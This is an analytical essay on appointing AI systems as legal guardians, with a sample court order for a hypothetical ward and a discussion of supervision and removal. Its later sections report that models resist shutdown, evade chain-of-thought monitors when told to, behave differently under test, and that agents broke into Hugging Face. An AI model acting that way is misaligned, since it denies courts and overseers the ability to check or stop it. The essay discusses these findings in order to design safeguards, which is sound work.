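
No legislature seems to have written a procedure for appointing an AI as guardian, so any rules must be inferred from human guardianship. April Parks could petition for guardianship, present the medical evidence and then receive the guardian's powers herself. To avoid the same conflict of interest, neither the AI nor its developer should allege that an adult needs protection, assess the adult's capacity or decide the case.

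The Uniform Act already contains many of the safeguards this would require. The professional who evaluates the adult must not stand to gain or lose from the result. Anyone who sells services to the adult can become her guardian only if they are a relative or the court finds, by clear and convincing evidence, that they are the best qualified candidate and that the appointment is in her interest. The maker of a chatbot she already subscribes to would have to meet that test.

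The developer may be the first to notice trouble, for example if an elderly user asks the same question ten times a day, and the user may come to harm if the developer has to stay silent. The developer could report to the public agency that protects vulnerable adults, which would investigate and decide whether to petition for a guardian. The developer would then be ineligible for the appointment, so it could not earn anything from the report. This rule would sometimes exclude the company that knows the adult best, but a company with millions of users has far more chances than a daughter to profit from reporting concerns.

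Software could also undo the separation without anyone intending it. A psychologist might use an AI to score a test, a court visitor might use one to draft a report, and a judge might use one to summarise the file. If all three tools ran on the same model as the proposed guardian, one error could pass through every stage, even though three different people had signed the papers. All three people should disclose what software they used, and the psychologist should examine the adult in person.

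None of this needs new technology. It needs disclosure rules and a court that chooses the supplier itself.

### Scope

An AI should have only the powers on a list, and something other than the AI should enforce the list. For example, a bank can check each payment request against the list and reject any that it doesn't allow, so that a confused or manipulated AI can misuse only the powers it was given. Instructing a language model never to pay strangers isn't enough, because the model may misapply the instruction or a fraudster may talk it into an exception.

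Human guardianship works partly this way. Under the Uniform Act, a bank must not accept a conservator's authority if it knows or reasonably believes that the conservator is exceeding it. But this rule depends on a clerk noticing the problem, while a payment system can check every transaction.

The list can still permit more than the judge realises. Permission to "pay the bills" covers a forged electricity bill. Limiting payments to one account number and $200 a month would exclude that bill, unless the forger controls the account. Leaving a power off the list may not remove it. Under the Act, a guardian with good cause to fear significant harm can keep a friend or relative away from the ward for up to seven business days, or a stranger for up to 60 days, without asking the court. If a company became a guardian and made its decisions through an AI, the AI might in practice exercise that power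 unless the order expressly excluded it.

Existing technology is good enough to limit an AI guardian's authority over money, because banks can already restrict payees and amounts. It is not good enough for medical care, because a hospital's computer can check that a guardian has the power to consent to an operation, but not whether the patient would have wanted it. A human guardian should make medical decisions, with an AI supplying information at most.

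### Counsel

The ward needs an advocate who has no obligations to the AI's developer and can read all of the AI's records, including its conversations with her. If the AI logs 30 actions a day, a lawyer preparing for a hearing after 180 days has 5,400 entries to check, which would take 90 hours at a minute each. A different AI could sort the entries and flag unusual ones far faster.

It is harder to see an AI replacing the lawyer. New York's ban on unlicensed legal practice applies to "any natural person". A bill there would extend it to chatbots whose output would break the rules if it came from a person, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws*. The article criticizes the bill for treating a chatbot that advises the public like a tool that a lawyer uses internally. The distinction is useful for wards because a lawyer who uses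 an AI to search the records remains answerable for what it misses.

An AI advocate might come from the same developer as the AI guardian, or share its blind spots because both learned from similar data. Its conversations with the ward also might not be confidential. In Cheong's story, a child's grandparents sue Brad for custody and try to obtain everything he has told Amer. A ward who feared something similar would have good reason not to confide in an AI advocate.

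Even a loyal human lawyer can fail a ward whose wishes the guardian has shaped. Krook notes that the media have blamed chatbots for a Belgian man's self-harm and for encouraging a young man to try to murder the Queen of England. These extreme cases don't show how easily a chatbot could sway an ordinary user, but an AI guardian might talk for months with an adult whose judgement is impaired.

Suppose a ward has talked to her AI guardian every day for six months and tells her lawyer that she wants to keep it. A client-directed lawyer must argue for that, so the court may hear only the case for keeping the AI. The judge can't just disregard the ward's wishes, because she may have good reasons for liking the help. But the lawyer can record her wishes before the AI starts work, so that the court can later see how they have changed. If they have changed a lot, the court could appoint a guardian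 ad litem, or have a person take over the AI's tasks for a few weeks before the lawyer asks her again.

The order could also restrict what the AI says to the ward. New York passed rules of this kind for children in October 2026. A chatbot must not lead a minor to believe that it has "an authority figure role", according to Khaleej Times' *New York passes law restricting minors' use of AI chatbots* (2026). It also must not use flattery or encourage secrecy, according to Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told the Associated Press, the station's source, that some of the law's categories were broad or undefined, and questioned where ordinary conversation ends and prohibited behaviour begins.

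Courts could avoid most of that difficulty by not letting an AI with power over a ward chat with her. Software that pays bills has to send receipts, but it doesn't have to make conversation. If she wants a chatbot, she can use one from a different developer.

### Time limits

An AI's access to a ward's money should depend on a digital key that the bank checks before each transaction. The court would set the date on which the key expires, and only a new court order could replace it. The AI's access would then end on that date even if nobody told the bank that the order had ended, whereas a bank that wasn't told might go on honouring a human guardian's paper certificate.

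Computer systems routinely use keys that expire, and the Uniform Act already allows for appointments that end automatically. It limits an emergency guardian to 60 days, with one possible extension of up to 60 more. Courts would probably find time limits harder to administer than banks would, since many courts can't count their open guardianships.

Somebody other than the developer has to control the expiry date, or the company could extend its own authority. Delay is a bigger risk. E.A., the woman in California who waited almost a year for a trial, remained under a conservatorship that was supposed to expire. A court with too many AI cases might extend every key until it had time for a hearing, which would make the time limit largely ineffective.

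Even a key that expires on time can leave the ward without help, so the order needs a fallback that works without the AI. The developer will also still have what it learned about her, so the order should require it to give the records to the court and the ward's lawyer, and to delete its own copy once any dispute is over.

### An order for Ruth

Ruth, the hypothetical 78-year-old who lost $15,000 to a caller posing as her bank, would be a good candidate for a narrow order because she needs help only with her $90,000 in savings and her $1,400 in monthly bills.

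Her order could probably take the form of a protective arrangement, the Uniform Act's single-issue order. Since software can't hold an office, the judge would appoint a master, perhaps a local accountant, to use the AI and answer for it. This is an invented draft, not an existing form:

| Term of the order | How it takes effect |
|---|---|
| The AI pays Ruth's recurring bills to listed accounts, up to $1,700 a month | The bank rejects its other payments |
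| The AI delays any transfer above $500 for 24 hours and alerts the master, but can't cancel it | The bank releases the money after 24 hours unless a judge blocks it |
| The AI can't restrict Ruth's contacts or move her | It has no access to her phone, post, lease or medical decisions |
| Ruth's lawyer may read all the AI's records | The bank and the developer each send copies |
| The AI loses access after 180 days unless the court renews the order | Its key expires, and the court sets a hearing for day 150 |
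| Fixed bills continue for 30 days after that | The bank pays them by standing order |

If the judge made the order on 1 March, the AI would lose access on 28 August.

It is sensible to let an AI delay payments because a mistaken delay does little harm. Suppose that over six months it holds up twelve genuine payments and one fraudulent payment of $15,000. Ruth waits an extra day for each of the twelve, and someone has a chance to save the $15,000. The master should be able to release a payment immediately if, say, a plumber needs the money to fix a burst pipe.

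A caller could get around the $500 threshold by asking Ruth for $499 at a time, and 180 such payments would take $89,820, almost all her savings. The judge could largely prevent this by also delaying any transfer that takes her monthly total above $1,000, which is what she has left after her bills. About $6,000 could then leave her account without a delay during the order.

The delay may also achieve nothing by itself, because Ruth could still believe the caller the next day. A person has to act within the 24 hours. The master could phone her, find out who is asking for the money and, if it looks like fraud, ask the judge to block the payment. If the court can't rule that quickly, the order would have to let the master hold the money for a few more days. Letting the AI cancel payments would be quicker, but the AI would then decide how Ruth could use her savings, which is close to making it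 her conservator.

Most of this order needs no AI. Standing orders can pay fixed bills, and a bank could delay large transfers under a simple rule. The AI is useful mainly for judgements such as whether a higher electricity bill is genuine. Suppose Ruth understood and agreed to a delay on large transfers that she could not switch off during a phone call. If that were enough to protect her, the judge would have to refuse the order because a less restrictive alternative was available.

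## Supervising and removing an AI guardian: reports, review and termination

Under the invented order for Ruth, the judge holds a hearing on day 150 to decide whether the AI may go on paying her bills. The judge needs to know how well it has worked, which is fairly easy to check for software that pays bills. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) considers a much harder case, an AI so far beyond human ability that nobody could tell whether it was doing its job.

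### An authority nobody can judge

Rost's AI has a role in government and is not anyone's guardian, but he limits it much as a court might limit a guardian. His specification has five conditions:

- The AI is far more capable than any person or human institution in many of the matters that governments deal with.
- Its authority covers only a specified domain, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty.
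- National, regional and local governments keep every power not expressly given to the AI.
- Human institutions can constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve it.
- People must reauthorise it at set intervals.

Rost also assumes that the AI at least tries to do what it is supposed to do, so his objections apply even to a well-meaning AI. He tests the arrangement on six dimensions and treats each as necessary.

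| Dimension | What it requires | What would go wrong | Rost's view of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for decisions | They can't follow the AI's reasoning | New political theory |
| Accountability | Overseers can see what the AI did, make it explain and impose consequences | They can't judge its performance | Mostly technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct the AI or shut it down | It could overcome the limits it is supposed to accept | Technical progress, though this is disputed |
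| Non-domination | People can effectively contest its decisions | It could interfere with them at will, even if it never did | New political theory |
| Subsidiarity | It has power only where lower levels of government can't manage | It keeps gaining tasks because it does them better | Limits that an independent body enforces |
| Institutional resilience | Everything else keeps working if it fails | Too much depends on a single system | Several AIs that check one another |

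Rost calls the failures of legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity and resilience structural because they would remain however the AI was built. He thinks better institutions could repair the failures of subsidiarity and resilience. Those of legitimacy and non-domination are harder to repair because existing theories assume that people can understand whoever governs them.

This conclusion may seem to follow from the definitions, because Rost took his tests largely from democratic theory and applied them to something he had defined as beyond human understanding. He replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions, such as central banks and the European Commission. An institution can therefore pass some of them, but the verdict on the AI still depends mostly on the assumption that nobody can judge it. The more useful part of the paper explains what stops working when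 nobody can judge the AI.

### How three checks fail together

Rost divides accountability into transparency, answerability and sanctions. For a central bank, each can make up for weakness in the others. If the bank's minutes reveal little, legislators can still question its governor, with help from their own economists. If the governor's answers are evasive, legislators can check whether inflation is on target and appoint someone else when the term ends.

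Now suppose that the overseers can't judge the work of the AI they supervise:

1. The AI gives them a complete record of its reasoning. They can't follow it, so transparency tells them little.
2. They ask for an explanation. They can't tell a correct one from one that merely sounds convincing, so answerability doesn't help either.
3. They consider removing the AI. They don't know whether it has done badly, so they don't know when to use the sanction. A very capable AI might also be able to get around it.

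Extra checks add little if they all depend on the same thing, as the petitioner, doctor and judge did in April Parks's cases. If the overseers understand only half of the bad decisions, the three checks together can catch at most half, and a fourth that relied on the same understanding would not raise that limit.

Guardianship law already deals with a milder version of this problem. A ward with dementia often can't judge her guardian's work, so the law has a court do it. Rost's problem arises only if the court can't judge the guardian either.

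Expiry is also more reliable than the other checks, since a judge doesn't have to understand an AI to let its order lapse. But a judge who can't tell good work from bad would be guessing at each renewal. If the ward has come to depend on the AI, the judge will probably keep renewing the order.

### Judging results instead of reasoning

Rost suggests restricting such an AI to areas where people can assess it by its results. Paying Ruth's bills is one such area. The judge can see from the bank's records whether the electricity company was paid, without needing to know how the model read the bill. Courts supervise human guardians in much the same way, without knowing their thoughts.

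The checks are then separate again. The bank's records don't depend on what a visitor sees in Ruth's kitchen, and the visitor doesn't depend on Ruth's memory. If the AI misses a payment, any one of these checks could reveal it.

This reply works less well for decisions with no known right answer to check them against. If an AI moves Ruth to a nursing home and she doesn't fall there, she might not have fallen at home either. An investment for a 30-year-old ward may take decades to succeed or fail, and the court's order comes up for renewal long before then.

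Some decisions are also too rare to judge by results. If the AI makes 200 payments without an error, the judge can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate on similar payments is below about 1.5 per cent. But a ward may move to a nursing home only once, and the judge can infer very little from one successful move about whether the next ward's move will go well.

Results are least useful when the AI can influence the evidence. Suppose it chooses the ward's carers, arranges the visitor's appointments and talks to the ward every day. The carers' notes, the visitor's report and the ward's testimony would all depend partly on the AI, so all three checks could fail together even if each person understood what they saw. This is a good reason to give an AI that manages a ward's money no other role in her life.

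A good record can itself lead to wider powers. Rost describes three ways this happens, and each could happen to Ruth:

- The judge is pleased with the payments and adds medical appointments to the order.
- The accountant supervising the AI falls ill, the AI hires a care agency in an emergency, and the court approves it afterwards.
- The order lets the AI pay for home care without saying who chooses the hours, so the AI ends up choosing them.

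The judge can largely prevent this by holding a new hearing for each new power and asking for evidence about that power, because two years of paying the electricity bill correctly is not evidence that the AI can choose a care agency.

### Reports: the AI's account and other people's records

An AI could report far more often and in far more detail than the New York company that vouched for Judith Zbiegniewicz's apartment, but the court would still need someone else's record to compare with the AI's account.

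| Question for the court | The AI's account | A record the AI doesn't control | What may remain unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the electricity company get its money? | Payment log | Bank statement | Very little |
| Is the home warm? | Heating bills it paid | A visitor's own inspection | Conditions between visits |
| Does the ward want to keep the AI? | Summary of her messages | A private talk with her lawyer | Whether the AI has shaped her answer |
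| Why did the AI delay a payment? | Its written explanation | None | Whether the explanation is true |

The last row is the most difficult. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers read it, often with the help of other software, to look for signs of misbehaviour. A judge might expect to use it in the same way, as a record of the guardian's real reasons.

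OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives a reason for caution. It reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has lower monitorability than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that people or software are less able to detect misbehaviour from its reasoning. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI instructed it to avoid detection in tests, the company's monitors sometimes missed what it did.

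A model can become more trustworthy and harder to check at the same time. OpenAI also found that Astra behaves better than Sol, receiving about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. If those flags relied partly on the written reasoning, some of the fall could come from monitors catching less misbehaviour, though OpenAI's other tests also found Astra better at staying within its authority.

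Most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests in which testers asked for it, so it doesn't show that Astra would mislead a court. But OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading the chain of thought. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by looped Transformers, a design that Astra uses. They mainly feared that other companies would take the technique further, until people could not read a model's reasoning at all.

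A court should therefore investigate an AI's explanation, much as it would a human guardian's. If Ruth's AI says it delayed a payment because the payee was new, someone can look up whether she has paid that account before. If nobody could check the AI's explanation for a certain kind of decision, the AI probably shouldn't make decisions of that kind.

### Review: outsiders inside the companies

Bank statements and visits show only how an AI has treated Ruth so far, so somebody also has to examine the model for faults that haven't appeared yet. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside researchers examine models from inside the companies, as "embedded evaluators".

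Outsiders used to test mainly the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late to catch some serious problems. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, gives the example of OpenAI's own agents breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer. That problem arose during development, long before any final test. Apollo adds that many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures as well as on its model.

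Outside reviewers have found vulnerabilities in AI companies' monitoring. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that one of its staff found several new ones in three weeks of testing Anthropic's internal monitoring. A later three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring, with a researcher from Redwood Research, also found some. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports repeatedly, and after reviewing the February 2026 report, it expected Anthropic to revise the public version (METR, 2026).

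Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was getting "employee-like access" and would publish its results. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised similar access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November with four organisations: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

Apollo's evaluators have less access at OpenAI than an employee would. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that they may talk freely only to staff OpenAI has approved in advance, and that they cannot read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to others, that the field has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

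Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports, under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

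That last right is valuable because a reviewer who has to list what they couldn't check at least tells the judge where the gaps are. New York's court examiners could leave a ward's file unreviewed for years without anyone noticing.

The companies still choose their own reviewers. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report, says that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic disputed that this described all its talks. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control what they publish, but that it keeps the right to approve new evaluators' reports.

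Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, has a further conflict of interest. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Accenture may do the job well, but a court wouldn't accept a visitor who was also the guardian's business partner.

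A guardianship court would need different terms. It should choose the evaluator itself and make the developer pay. The evaluator should report to the judge and the ward's lawyer, with any trade secrets in a sealed part of the report. The court should require the developer to agree to these terms before the appointment. Rost describes *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a secret risk score in sentencing. The developer claimed trade secret protection, and the court required only warnings about the score's limits.

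The evaluator would also have to ask different questions from those asked at OpenAI, where Apollo is investigating whether models work covertly against their developers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own tests for behaviour such as deception. A model could pass such tests and still be bad at spotting a forged electricity bill. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so the court should compare test results with the model's record in ordinary use.

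Reviews also go out of date quickly. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A developer may replace an AI guardian's model twice before the next hearing, whereas a human guardian would still be the same person. The order should therefore name the approved version and require the court's permission for any major change.

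### Termination: the order, the access and the ward

To end an AI guardian's authority, a judge has to withdraw its legal power, something has to stop the software from acting, and the ward or somebody else has to be ready to take over.

Any one of these can happen without the others. If the judge ends the order but the software keeps its access, it goes on spending Ruth's money without legal authority. If its access fails while the order is in force, nobody pays the bills. If the order and the access end on the same day but Ruth hasn't looked at a bill in three years, she may lose her electricity.

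A judge can't fine or jail software, so an order to stop works only if the AI's developers have built it to obey or if something outside the AI cuts it off.

Building it to obey is the problem of corrigibility. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, even though it would by default have reasons to resist. They set four minimum requirements. The AI must:

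- tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to change it or turn it off
- not manipulate or deceive its programmers
- tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them
- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, including in any new systems it creates

An AI that pursues a goal might resist shutdown because it would achieve less of that goal once off. The obvious remedy is a reward for shutting down when told to, but Soares and colleagues show that the size of the reward matters. In this invented example, an AI gets 10 points for finishing its work and has a 50 per cent chance of being told to stop. It can also use 1 point's worth of work to change that chance to 10 or 90 per cent. The table gives its expected score, with its best choice in bold.

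| Points for obeying an order to stop | It leaves the decision alone | It makes the order less likely | It makes the order more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.0 | **8.5** | 4.5 |
| 10 | **10.0** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | **18.9** |

If obeying is worth too little, the AI does better by discouraging the order, and if it is worth too much, the AI does better by provoking the order, perhaps by misbehaving. Setting the values equal removes both incentives in this simple case. But Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all their requirements, one of which is that any new systems the AI builds will also obey. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes a way to make almost any goal corrigible without worsening performance.

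How much today's models resist shutdown is disputed. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses a study that gave thirteen models maths problems and warned them partway through that continuing would shut them down. The three most capable models, all since superseded, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the researchers told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0 and 2 per cent in two of the models but only to 72 per cent in the third. The most forceful instruction reduced the third model's rate to 2 per cent.

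Thorstad considers this weak evidence of a threat to humanity. The evidence comes from one harmless task, most of the resistance came from one model, and another team eliminated it in three models by giving clearer instructions. He seems right, but a guardianship court has to worry about much smaller harms than human extinction. If a million AI guardians received an order to stop and 2 per cent ignored it, 20,000 wards would have a guardian acting without authority.

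If the AI's access ends when the guardianship order does, the court doesn't have to rely on the AI to obey. Soares and colleagues think it unwise to build an AI that would resist if it could, because one more intelligent than people might find a way around its limits. This is a strong argument against giving such an AI broad powers, but a weak one against having a bank refuse payments from software that reads bills.

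Rost sees a paradox in asking a very capable AI to accept limits that it could overcome. He compares such an AI with the Roman dictator, whom the Senate could appoint in an emergency for at most six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, resigned after sixteen days. But he lived among people who expected him to resign and could make him suffer if he didn't, and an AI may not face that pressure.

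Soares and colleagues define corrigibility in terms of the AI's creators, so a perfectly corrigible AI might follow its developer's instructions over the judge's. The court therefore needs power over the developer as well, and a way to cut off the AI if the developer refuses to cooperate or goes out of business.

It is easy to neglect the ward's ability to manage after the guardianship ends while everything is going well. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people and companies stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which makes them need the AI more. The paper is about whole economies, but the same could happen in Ruth's family. She might stop reading her bills, and her daughter Miriam might never learn which account pays for what.

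The court could require the AI to keep a short, current list of Ruth's bills and accounts that Miriam can read. Ruth could also pay one bill herself each month, which would keep her in practice and give her evidence if she later asks for her rights back. That evidence matters most in states where the ward has to prove that the order should end.

### One guardian with a million wards

The guardian April Parks often had between 50 and 100 wards. Developers can copy an AI for little more than the cost of the computing, so one model could serve millions of people, and every copy would have the same strengths and faults.

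Suppose that human guardians seriously harm 2 per cent of a million wards each year, or 20,000 people. Suppose also that an AI guardian for the same wards makes no ordinary mistakes but has a 1 per cent chance each year of a fault that harms all of them, such as misreading a new kind of benefits letter. The AI would harm an average of 10,000 people a year, half as many as the human guardians do. But it would have about a 90 per cent chance of getting through ten years without harming anyone, so a court could learn little about the danger from a clean record. When the fault came, every court would need to help all its wards at once.

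Removing the AI could then be almost as harmful as keeping it. When Parks abandoned dozens of wards, she overloaded the county's public guardian. If one caseworker can look after 20 people, replacing an AI with a million wards would take 50,000 caseworkers. A judge who knows that nobody could take over will hesitate to remove even a bad guardian, as some judges in New York apparently did. The developer could also use the lack of a replacement to resist the court's demands.

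On the other hand, a court's evaluator could test an AI on 10,000 invented wards before its first appointment, with forged bills, greedy relatives and sudden illnesses. Nobody can test a human guardian on that many cases. If the AI made no serious error, the evaluator could be 95 per cent confident that the AI's error rate on such cases was below 0.03 per cent. That would still allow up to 300 serious errors among a million wards who each faced one such decision, but few human guardians could be shown to be so reliable. The result would apply only to real cases that resembled the invented ones.

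An AI guardian's mistakes are also easier to learn from. If a daughter acting as guardian misreads a benefits letter, the court may correct her, but other guardians will go on misreading it. If an auditor finds the same mistake in one copy of an AI, the developer can correct every copy within days and search the records for other wards it affected. The correction could spread a new fault just as quickly, so the developer should first try it on a few thousand wards.

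Rost proposes using several systems to avoid dependence on one. Courts could approve twenty models from different developers and let none serve more than 50,000 of the million wards. If a court removed one, each of the other nineteen would take on about 2,600 more wards, an increase of roughly 5 per cent. This would not help much if all twenty had learned the same mistake from similar data, so the evaluator should give them the same test cases and check how often they fail the same ones.
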